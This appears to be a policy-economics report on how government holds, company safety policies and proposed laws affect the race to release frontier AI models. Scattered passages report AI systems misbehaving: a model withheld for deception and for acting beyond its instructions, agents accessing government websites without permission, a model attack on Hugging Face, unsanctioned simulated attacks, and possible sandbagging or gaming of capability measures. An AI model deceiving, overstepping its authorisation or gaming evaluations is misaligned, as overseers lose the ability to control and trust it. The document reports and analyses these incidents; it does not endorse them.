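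## How an AI release differs from a drug or fund launch

Vaccine makers that came second still had buyers because governments had ordered their doses in advance. AI developers have no such orders. Their customers can switch models within days, and some of their competitors never submit anything to a US agency. AI developers can also use an unreleased model themselves, which a drug company can't do with an unapproved drug.

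### How long a lead lasts

Much of the public data on model usage comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets app developers reach hundreds of AI models through a single connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's figures with customer records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and finds that the leading model usually stays in first place for only a few months. The ten most-used models of December 2025 handled around 60 percent of OpenRouter's traffic that month, up from about 30 percent in September. None of the ten existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year.

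If first place lasts three months, the 13-day hold on GPT-5.6 would use up a seventh of that time, and the 19-day hold on Fable 5 a fifth. Pioneering medical devices also lose about a seventh of their time alone on the market to slower review, but their extra wait is more than seven months. Two weeks can take as large a share of an AI developer's lead because newer models replace older ones so quickly. This assumes that rivals launch on schedule. If every developer waits two weeks, each one's lead starts two weeks later but lasts just as long.

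A new model also seems to take relatively few customers from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. The earlier release of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, had mostly added new usage. Demirer and colleagues had no control group for these before-and-after comparisons, but data on consumer apps show a similar pattern. Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) reports that every major release between May 2023 and December 2025 enlarged the whole market.

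Launching early is still valuable. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35 percent in part of the third quarter, to more than $40bn, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Financial Times figures quoted in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). The increase is roughly $10bn a year, or $200m a week. If GPT-5.6 caused all of it, the 13-day hold cost OpenAI about $370m. The true cost was probably lower, but the $100m a week in the earlier examples is at least the right order of magnitude.

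However, most of that money comes from selling sooner, as with the four months that Praluent's makers gained from their voucher. OpenAI would have earned that share even without a rival, so only the part that depends on beating Anthropic gives OpenAI a reason to race.

### Whether early customers stay

A short lead could still be worth a lot if the customers it attracts never leave. Fradkin (2025) found that adoption of a new model levels off within weeks, so a developer quickly learns how many customers it has won. But *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's study of its traffic, found that most users soon stop using any given model.

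There were some exceptions. About 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still active in the fifth month, a far higher share than among those who started later. According to the study, a model wins lasting customers by being the first to solve a problem they have, because they build their systems around it and then have little reason to rebuild them for a slightly better model. The study also argues that a developer can win such customers only while its model is considered state of the art.

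If that is right, a two-week hold could do a developer lasting damage, because a rival might solve the same problem in the meantime and keep the customers. The advantage of launching first would be closer to the generic makers' 180 days of exclusivity than to Praluent's one-month lead. But the study identified the loyal groups first and then attributed their loyalty to technical breakthroughs, without checking what problems these customers had solved. People who try a model in its first month may instead be more committed users to begin with.

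OpenRouter also has a commercial interest in the subject. It takes a fee of about 5 percent on what customers spend, and it has more to offer customers who use several models than those who need only one. This is a reason to be wary of its enthusiasm for using many models, but less of a reason to doubt its evidence that some customers stay loyal to one.

Other data on loyalty seem to conflict. On Azure, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90 percent of their usage. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8 percent of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models. But Ramp, which can see what its customers buy because it issues corporate credit cards, reports in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) that 52 percent of businesses paying OpenAI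 or Anthropic paid both, and that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor.

These findings are compatible if a firm runs each application on one model but keeps an account with a second developer, because it would then look loyal until it had a reason to switch developers.

### Where customers went while Fable 5 was offline

The June hold gave Anthropic's customers a reason to switch to other developers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned online article, tracked each developer's share of OpenRouter traffic that month. It gets some dates of the hold wrong, so its figures deserve some caution.

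| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (maker of GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The table doesn't really support the article's conclusion that GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost after withdrawing Fable 5 on June 12. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16 at a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would have attracted users anyway. The four other Chinese developers together lost 8.5 points after the week of June 9, while Anthropic lost 3.1.

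Anthropic's share of traffic in late June was also only 1.5 percentage points below its level before Fable 5 came out. Because the total had grown, Anthropic was handling over a fifth more traffic than in the first week of June.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, and OpenAI has less than 5 percent of the traffic there. Ramp's data covers a broader group of American businesses. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.4 points in June, to 42.4 percent, while OpenAI's share stayed at about 39.5 percent. A firm that halved its use of Claude would still count as a customer, so these figures don't show that usage held up, but few firms can have left altogether.

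The Next Web points out in *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* that the hold made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the best publicly available model. OpenAI held that position for almost three weeks and gained practically no business customers from it. One likely reason is that Anthropic could still sell its older Opus and Sonnet models, which most of its customers already used.

Fable 5 did not sell especially well after it returned, either. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in the following month, Fable 5 made up 6 percent of the tokens (the units of text developers charge for) that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4 percent of what they spent there. GPT-5.6 Sol made up about a quarter of both at OpenAI. In July, Fable 5 earned about three-quarters as much as Sol from these businesses, even though it performed better and returned eight days before Sol's general release.

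Ramp blames the price, since Fable 5 cost twice as much as Sol. The hold may have contributed, because Fable 5 came back with a classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often. But customers could evidently do without the best model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that Opus, Fable and Sol together accounted for only 45 percent of tokens, down from a peak of 53 percent in August, as some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff.

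A short lead in AI therefore seems to be worth much less than one in bitcoin funds, where a three-day lead gave ProShares almost the whole market. It may be worth more than Praluent's one-month lead, because an AI model has only a few months to earn back its cost. The exception would be a model that is first to do something customers badly need, though there is little evidence so far that those customers stay loyal.

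### What a hold does to development

In June 2026 the AI commentator Andrew Curran objected to calling the hold on GPT-5.6 a pause. He wrote that it slowed the release of models but not how fast companies could train them, so the gap between public and internal models would steadily widen. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted this in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* and largely agreed. On this view, OpenAI would work on its next model on the same schedule as before.

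Mowshowitz expected holds to keep public models a fixed amount behind developers' internal ones, while Curran predicted that the gap would widen steadily. A review of constant length would produce a fixed gap. With a 30-day review, the public always has the model that the developer had 30 days earlier. If some measure of ability doubles every six months, public models are always about 11 percent behind on it. The gap would widen steadily only if reviews got longer or progress sped up.

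Delaying a model's release could speed up AI progress. While officials test the finished model, its developer can use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. The developer may also have spare computing power, since it doesn't yet need chips to serve the model to the public. A drug company can't use a drug awaiting FDA approval to develop its next drug in this way.

Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the strongest could be released safely. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. This suggests that government review is only one cause of the gap between internal and public models, and perhaps not the main one. If developers themselves hold back their best models, a release gate has even less influence over what they build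 next.

The main reply to Curran is that developers pay for research with money from customers and investors. The day after the Fable 5 directive, Fortune (2026) suggested that investors might start to doubt whether Anthropic could stay at the cutting edge if the government kept restricting its models. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the holds "hugely bearish", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

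These fears look exaggerated for holds of two or three weeks. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue by May 2027 unchanged at $93bn. It lowered its pessimistic estimate of the company's value after a stock market listing from $750bn to $627bn, then raised it to about $720bn once the hold ended. These figures are one forecaster's estimates. Anthropic then priced its share offering on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected, so the hold doesn't seem to have cut it off from investors.

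A much longer hold, such as six months, would cost a developer about $5bn at $200m a week, and investors might not assume that the money was only delayed.

Developers also learn from their users, who find faults and uses that internal testers miss. A hold reduces this feedback but doesn't end it. OpenAI had about 20 customers using GPT-5.6 during its hold. Developers can also try out a model in other ways before launch. Demirer and colleagues note that OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter as "Optimus Alpha" before officially releasing it. If officials counted such trials as releases, developers would lose more feedback during a hold.

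Mowshowitz thought that the first few weeks of a review were "mostly 'free'" because developers need some of that time for other launch work. If a developer needs three weeks to prepare a launch and officials need 30 days for the review, doing both at once delays the release by only nine days. So a short review probably gives safety researchers little time to catch up and does little to hold back the American industry.

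### Rivals that need no approval

Officials who hold an AI model for review have to worry that Americans will use a foreign model instead, a problem the FDA never had with Sputnik V while it was reviewing vaccines. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the Fable 5 hold, two popular coding tools added it the same day.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, centered a public objection on this. He wrote that Trump had been right to see AI as a global race that America would win by favoring innovation, and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril". Axios described the risk as a speed limit that would apply to American companies but not Chinese ones.

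How much this matters depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are, and estimates vary widely. In June, Curran and Mowshowitz both put the gap at about nine months. In its report on July's spending, Ramp said open models in general were only a few months behind. Axios reported that in two security evaluations, Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, the subject of the US holds. None of these is a careful measurement of the overall gap. The size of the gap also depends on whether one compares Chinese models with the models American companies have released or with those they have built.

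A 30-day review would take a ninth of a nine-month lead or a third of a three-month lead. A review of fixed length delays every American launch by the same amount, so the lead would shrink only once unless the holds also slowed American research. Curran, by contrast, expected Chinese developers to start closing the gap as soon as the US slowed its releases.

There is little sign that American businesses turned to Chinese models because of the holds. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share using platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 5.8 percent in June, 6.1 percent in July and 6.4 percent in August, according to Ramp. That is about a quarter of a percentage point a month before the holds ended, and only slightly more afterward. In June, 96 percent of these businesses also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The measure is imperfect because the platforms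 also sell closed models.

Businesses also had reasons unrelated to holds for trying open models. They are much cheaper, and companies can adapt them and keep more control of their data, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. But GLM-5.2's cost advantage was smaller than its price per token suggested, because *Quantitative Analysis* notes that it used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000.

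Holds may even slow some Chinese developers. FutureSearch mentions reports that US officials suspected Chinese labs of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training their own systems on those models' answers. A developer that learns this way has to wait for the American release. Distillation can't explain all Chinese progress, but it means that a hold doesn't give every follower an extra month to catch up.

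Foreign open models create a more awkward problem for a competitor-tracking gate. If the gate relaxes once a comparable model is available, officials have to decide whether foreign models count. If they do, the least careful developer in the world can end the review of an American model by publishing something similar. Excluding them keeps the American safety standard in place, but officials may then hold back an American model while anyone can download a foreign one with the same dangerous abilities, and that would be hard to defend for long.

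The government could partly block the foreign models. Mowshowitz thought it could stop most use of open models above a certain level, because companies with an American presence would have to comply. He thought it could not stop a determined person from running one at home or renting a server in China.

### Whether rivals' launches have shortened testing

There is also some evidence, mostly from employees and testers who spoke to reporters, that developers have cut testing to launch early.

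The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, where it had previously allowed several months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources linked the change to pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

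That reply has some merit. An automated test can cover in an hour what once took a person a week, so a shorter test period isn't necessarily a worse one. But automation helps most with dangers that developers already know how to look for, and the tester's two months show that some dangers take time to find. These accounts also come from one company, and they can't show how long it would have tested without competitors. Hill and Stein's study of protein structures remains better evidence that competition reduces quality, although its subject is further from AI.

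The pressure continued in 2026. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios in June that developers had been on a "very rapid treadmill" of overtaking one another. Mowshowitz strongly disliked how the government was running the holds, but he still thought a little extra time had advantages because many releases felt rushed.

If testers get only a few days before a launch, even a two-week hold could more than double their time. But a developer that knows about the review in advance could leave some tests for the government to run, so the total amount of testing might hardly change.

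### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

In the 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell argued that copying drug approval without changes would suit frontier AI badly. They reasoned that the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, its risks can spread, and many parties share the work of building and deploying a model.

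The events of 2026 support the concern about defining the product. Officials let Fable 5 and Mythos 5 return on different dates although the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, so officials cleared a combination of model and safeguards that Anthropic could change again later, whereas a drug's formula stays the same after approval. The August framework helps by asking for versions close to public release, but it doesn't clearly define which models it covers.

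Some dangers of an AI model are easier to test for before release than others. AI has no equivalent of the two months of follow-up that the FDA asked of vaccine makers. Even after thousands of hours of staged attacks on Fable 5, Anthropic had missed a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found within days of the model's release. But officials can test fairly directly whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, so an approval gate is easier to justify for that ability than for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

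AI can also harm many people who don't use it, and requiring approval before release doesn't prevent all of that harm. In July, for example, an attack on Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI's testing program. A drug in a laboratory can't harm the public in this way. Carpenter and Ezell's objection is probably strongest here, because a regulator that waits for an application may act too late.

Responsibility is easiest to assign for closed models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Anthropic's models, but Anthropic could still withdraw Fable 5 everywhere within hours. Nobody can withdraw an open model this way, because anyone can download and alter it. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open models with at least ten providers each. The August framework exempts open models, so it covers only closed ones, for which approval is most workable.

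None of this makes approval impossible. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports it, but says governments should take several preparatory steps before applying it to frontier models. The US government reversed this order in 2026, holding back models before it had written any rules.

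## AI company policies and bills that tie timing to rivals

The largest developers published their own safety policies before the June holds. These policies list the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the safeguards it must have before it releases a model with those abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also explain how competitors' conduct can change these requirements, so each of their policies contains a private version of a competitor-tracking gate.

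### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development.

This version dates from April 2025. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version when it announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

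When OpenAI introduced the framework, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then lower its safeguards in that area only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and the company announces it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove it, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

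The company argues that a rival's careless release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect fewer people. The clause drew criticism in 2025, and Fortune (2025) names Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among the framework's critics.

A company could save a lot of time by lowering its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs adds about 20 percent to the computing power they need. On the same chips, a run that would take 100 days without monitoring takes about 120. A rival that doesn't monitor its runs would finish about 20 days sooner, which is worth almost $300m at the $100m a week used in earlier examples.

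Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions through a route other than the clause. When the company's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk from models that other developers have already released. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce publicly when this factor changes the group's judgment.

For biological and chemical weapons, however, OpenAI's framework measures how much more a model helps than the tools available in 2021. A model that reaches the High level by that standard stays there even if every competitor catches up.

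### How one release can loosen several bars

A clause like OpenAI's can't by itself eliminate safeguards, because each company must keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival that prompted the change. Suppose outsiders could score safeguards from 0 to 10. Three companies with such a clause normally release at 8, and a fourth releases a comparable model at 4. The other three can then drop to just above 4 but no lower, so the least careful developer sets the limit for the rest.

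Safeguards can fall further if companies overrate their own. Suppose each of the three overrates its safeguards by 10 percent and compares itself with the latest release. The next company aims for just above 4 and ends up at about 3.6. The company after that ends up at 3.3 and the last at 3.0, a quarter below the first release, though each believes it was more careful than the company before it.

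The condition about overall risk may not prevent this. Each company adjusts after the previous model has reached the market, so each can truthfully say its change adds little risk. OpenAI's promise to share evidence is a better protection if outsiders can check the evidence and rivals publish enough about their safeguards to allow a comparison.

### What Anthropic commits to

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

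Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

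An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. None of them covers the case in the last row of this table.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Every close rival can make such an argument | Match or exceed the rivals' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
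| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | No specific commitment | It would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress by automating research.

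Under the first commitment, Anthropic would use its lead for safety, much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who takes more precautions when the runner-up is further behind. But a rival can end Anthropic's delay by catching up, and one careless rival is enough to cancel the second commitment. The commitments are therefore weakest in a close race with a careless competitor, which is probably when they would matter most.

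The two companies also place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless. Anthropic's first commitment applies only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Such evidence may be hard to get because developers keep their strongest models private. The appendix doesn't require a delay if Anthropic is unsure how close its rivals are.

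Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. It would therefore be less likely than OpenAI to weaken those protections in response to a careless competitor.

### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model without a government order and while its competitors remained free to launch. It had already slowed some of its work in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: its models' attack on Hugging Face in July, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. The company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. (Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding successful answers.)

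OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence is useful in an assistant, but it makes unauthorized behavior more dangerous.

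The announcement came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to attract interest, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which OpenAI would have known.

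OpenAI gave up the GPT-6.1 upgrade but kept its place in the market, since it could still sell GPT-6 Astra and planned to build later versions from the same base model as GPT-6.1. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, roughly two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. Anthropic, its main rival, had launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, so OpenAI's upgrade came just after Anthropic's instead of before. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Fable 5.2.

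This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay of a few weeks for safety, but weaker evidence that it would accept a longer one, which would be a larger sacrifice. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. The week before, it had disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without permission, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. Its president was due at the White House the day after the announcement. A company with no recent incidents and less public attention might have decided differently.

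Jackson approved of the decision but objected to a private company making it. Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and trailing developers such as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had strong incentives to proceed despite safety concerns. The same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had therefore released a model with a related problem under its own standard.

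### What the public proposals would hold back

Several proposals would replace such individual decisions with common rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law that makes developers wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to their models' abilities. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would create emergency powers over dangerous models. A White House accord commits six companies to internal and external checks.

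| Proposal | What it holds back | For how long | Does rivals' progress matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's wait | Using a much stronger model to help build the next | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Apparently not |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Models beyond an agreed level of ability | Until safeguards are adequate | Yes, if developers move the limits as others advance |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing automatically; emergency orders can stop development, release or internal use | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Partly |
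| White House accord | Nothing | No wait | No |

### Amodei's wait before internal use

Amodei set out the wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The wait addresses internal use, which a release approval requirement does not cover. The proposed law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

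Like any fixed delay, the wait leaves lead pass-through at 1, so it doesn't make finishing first less attractive. It does slow everyone down, by an amount that depends on how much the new model speeds up research:

lost time = length of wait × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with the old model's help, and the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Without a wait, the work takes 120 days. With a 90-day wait, the developer does half the work at the old speed during the wait and the rest in 60 days, for a total of 150 days, 30 more than without the wait. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the work would take 18 days without the wait and 99 with it.

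The wait therefore delays research only slightly when AI barely speeds it up, but by almost the full length of the wait when AI speeds it up enormously. This suits a safety rule, since testers have the least time when progress is very fast. But it also means developers are most tempted to cheat when the rule matters most. Internal use is hard to see from outside, so enforcing the wait would depend heavily on the evaluators inside the companies.

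The effect on rivals depends on what a model must be "much stronger" than. If officials compared each model with the same developer's previous one, competitors' progress would not affect whether it had to wait. If they compared it with the best model anywhere, only the leader would wait, as under the August framework's coverage rule. Developers might also avoid the wait by making several small improvements instead of one large one.

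David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing established companies of shaping the rules to suit themselves. The wait would mainly affect developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The accusation applies better to mandatory assessments and outside testing, which a small company would find harder to afford.

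### Agreed limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past a limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

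OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3.

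Kaplan replied on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model far better at programming without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, and that they could easily game the measure, for instance by making a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without affecting its useful abilities.

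These objections to the yardstick are serious, but they don't rule out a limit. A set of difficult hacking or AI research tasks would measure the dangerous abilities more directly. It would be harder to agree on, though, and developers could train their models for those tasks or make them underperform on purpose.

With a good measure, this design could shift the race from faster development to safety work. Suppose a developer will reach the limit in week 10 but won't have adequate safeguards until week 20. If it trains its model a week faster, it still has to wait until week 20, so lead pass-through for faster development is 0. If it finishes the safeguards a week sooner, it can go past the limit a week sooner and gain $100m, so lead pass-through for safety work is 1.

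That would be much better than the races described so far, but only if the developer can prepare its safeguards while it is still training the model. If most of the work requires the finished model, finishing training a week earlier still puts the developer a week further ahead. The developer would also have reason to submit the weakest evidence that could pass, so an independent party would need to judge that evidence.

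The limits also bind only the companies that accept them. If a developer outside the agreement passed a limit, the companies inside it would have to decide whether to stay behind or raise the limit. If they raised it whenever an outsider got ahead, the whole group would in effect be adopting OpenAI's clause on careless rivals.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The publication Transformer compared the act with the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

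The bill doesn't require approval before release, so it sets no deadline for reviewing a new model. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's abilities and risks no later than the day it deploys the model, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The largest developers, those with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI development spending over three years, must also hire a licensed independent organization to assess their safeguards continuously.

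If the independent organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who can then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days and requires a written finding, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The secretary must state in each order what the developer has to do to end it, and must justify the order at a hearing.

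One provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, which would cost a developer about $1.9bn at $100m a week. In the earlier example, skipping a week of tests earned a net $40m, so it would stop being profitable if it raised the chance of these orders by about two percentage points. But officials could use the power only for imminent catastrophes, so skipping a test would often carry almost no risk of an order.

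Rivals' progress could affect whether a model counts as a catastrophic risk. Help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". If a rival's public model already gives the same help, a developer could argue that its own model no longer qualifies. A company under an order might ask the secretary to lift it because a foreign developer had published something similar. OpenAI avoids this problem by using the tools of 2021 for comparison.

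The same argument wouldn't work for every danger the bill covers. If a model carries out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, it makes no difference what else is available. For example, a developer whose agents broke into another company couldn't defend itself by pointing to a competitor's agents.

Whether the bill covers a company also depends mainly on its spending and computing power, not on whether it is ahead, so a developer just behind the leader has the same duties if it is large enough. But officials could raise the thresholds over time, and a company that trained a dangerous model cheaply might face only the lighter requirements.

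Emergency orders would become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would be treated more predictably than they were in June, but the change might not prevent another directive like the one against Fable 5, because officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

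Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the companies later agreed on deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for the controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

These commitments don't delay any model's release, so lead pass-through stays at 1. Each company has a date for hiring an auditor, but the audit has no deadline, and the company can release a model while it continues. Because all six companies have the same dates, none falls behind the others by hiring auditors or building a monitoring team, though a competitor outside the accord can avoid the expense. Developers might eventually use the audits as evidence that they are ready to pass an agreed limit.

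### The antitrust problem

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and Altman and Brockman's proposal would require developers to agree on much more. US law makes such agreements risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products is an obvious target. Generic drug makers that took payments to delay their launches faced the same objection. Both the government and customers can sue, and customers can recover three times their losses.

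Companies that agree to limit competition cannot rely on good intentions as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by its members by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that an industry that needs an exception should ask Congress for one.

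The president's signature doesn't provide that exception. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about their plan to support prices and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court ruled that this informal approval gave them no immunity.

The accord is probably fairly safe under antitrust law. Courts usually weigh the benefits of shared standards against any harm to competition, and hiring an auditor doesn't stop a company from launching whenever it likes. The risk would grow if participants discussed launch dates at the regular meetings. An agreement on how capable a model may be is also harder to defend than one on testing, because it directly limits the quality of what customers can buy.

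Companies can reduce the risk of being accused of collusion by deciding separately. Anthropic can decide on its own to delay a model because it is ahead, and rivals can read its intentions in its published policy. If several companies published matching policies and then delayed together, though, a customer might claim that they had secretly agreed. Companies could also promise to meet the same standard of evidence, as the vaccine makers did in 2020, with each free to launch once it has met that standard.

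A law is the safest solution because developers that obey a mandatory 90-day wait are not making an agreement with each other, and competitors are generally allowed to lobby for such a law together. This gives Amodei's plan an advantage over limits that companies set among themselves.

Congress has also made a narrower exception for emergencies. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give the participants a defense against antitrust claims. It used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. But the act exists mainly to help companies produce more of what the country needs, so it would be a poor fit for an agreement to release AI models more slowly.
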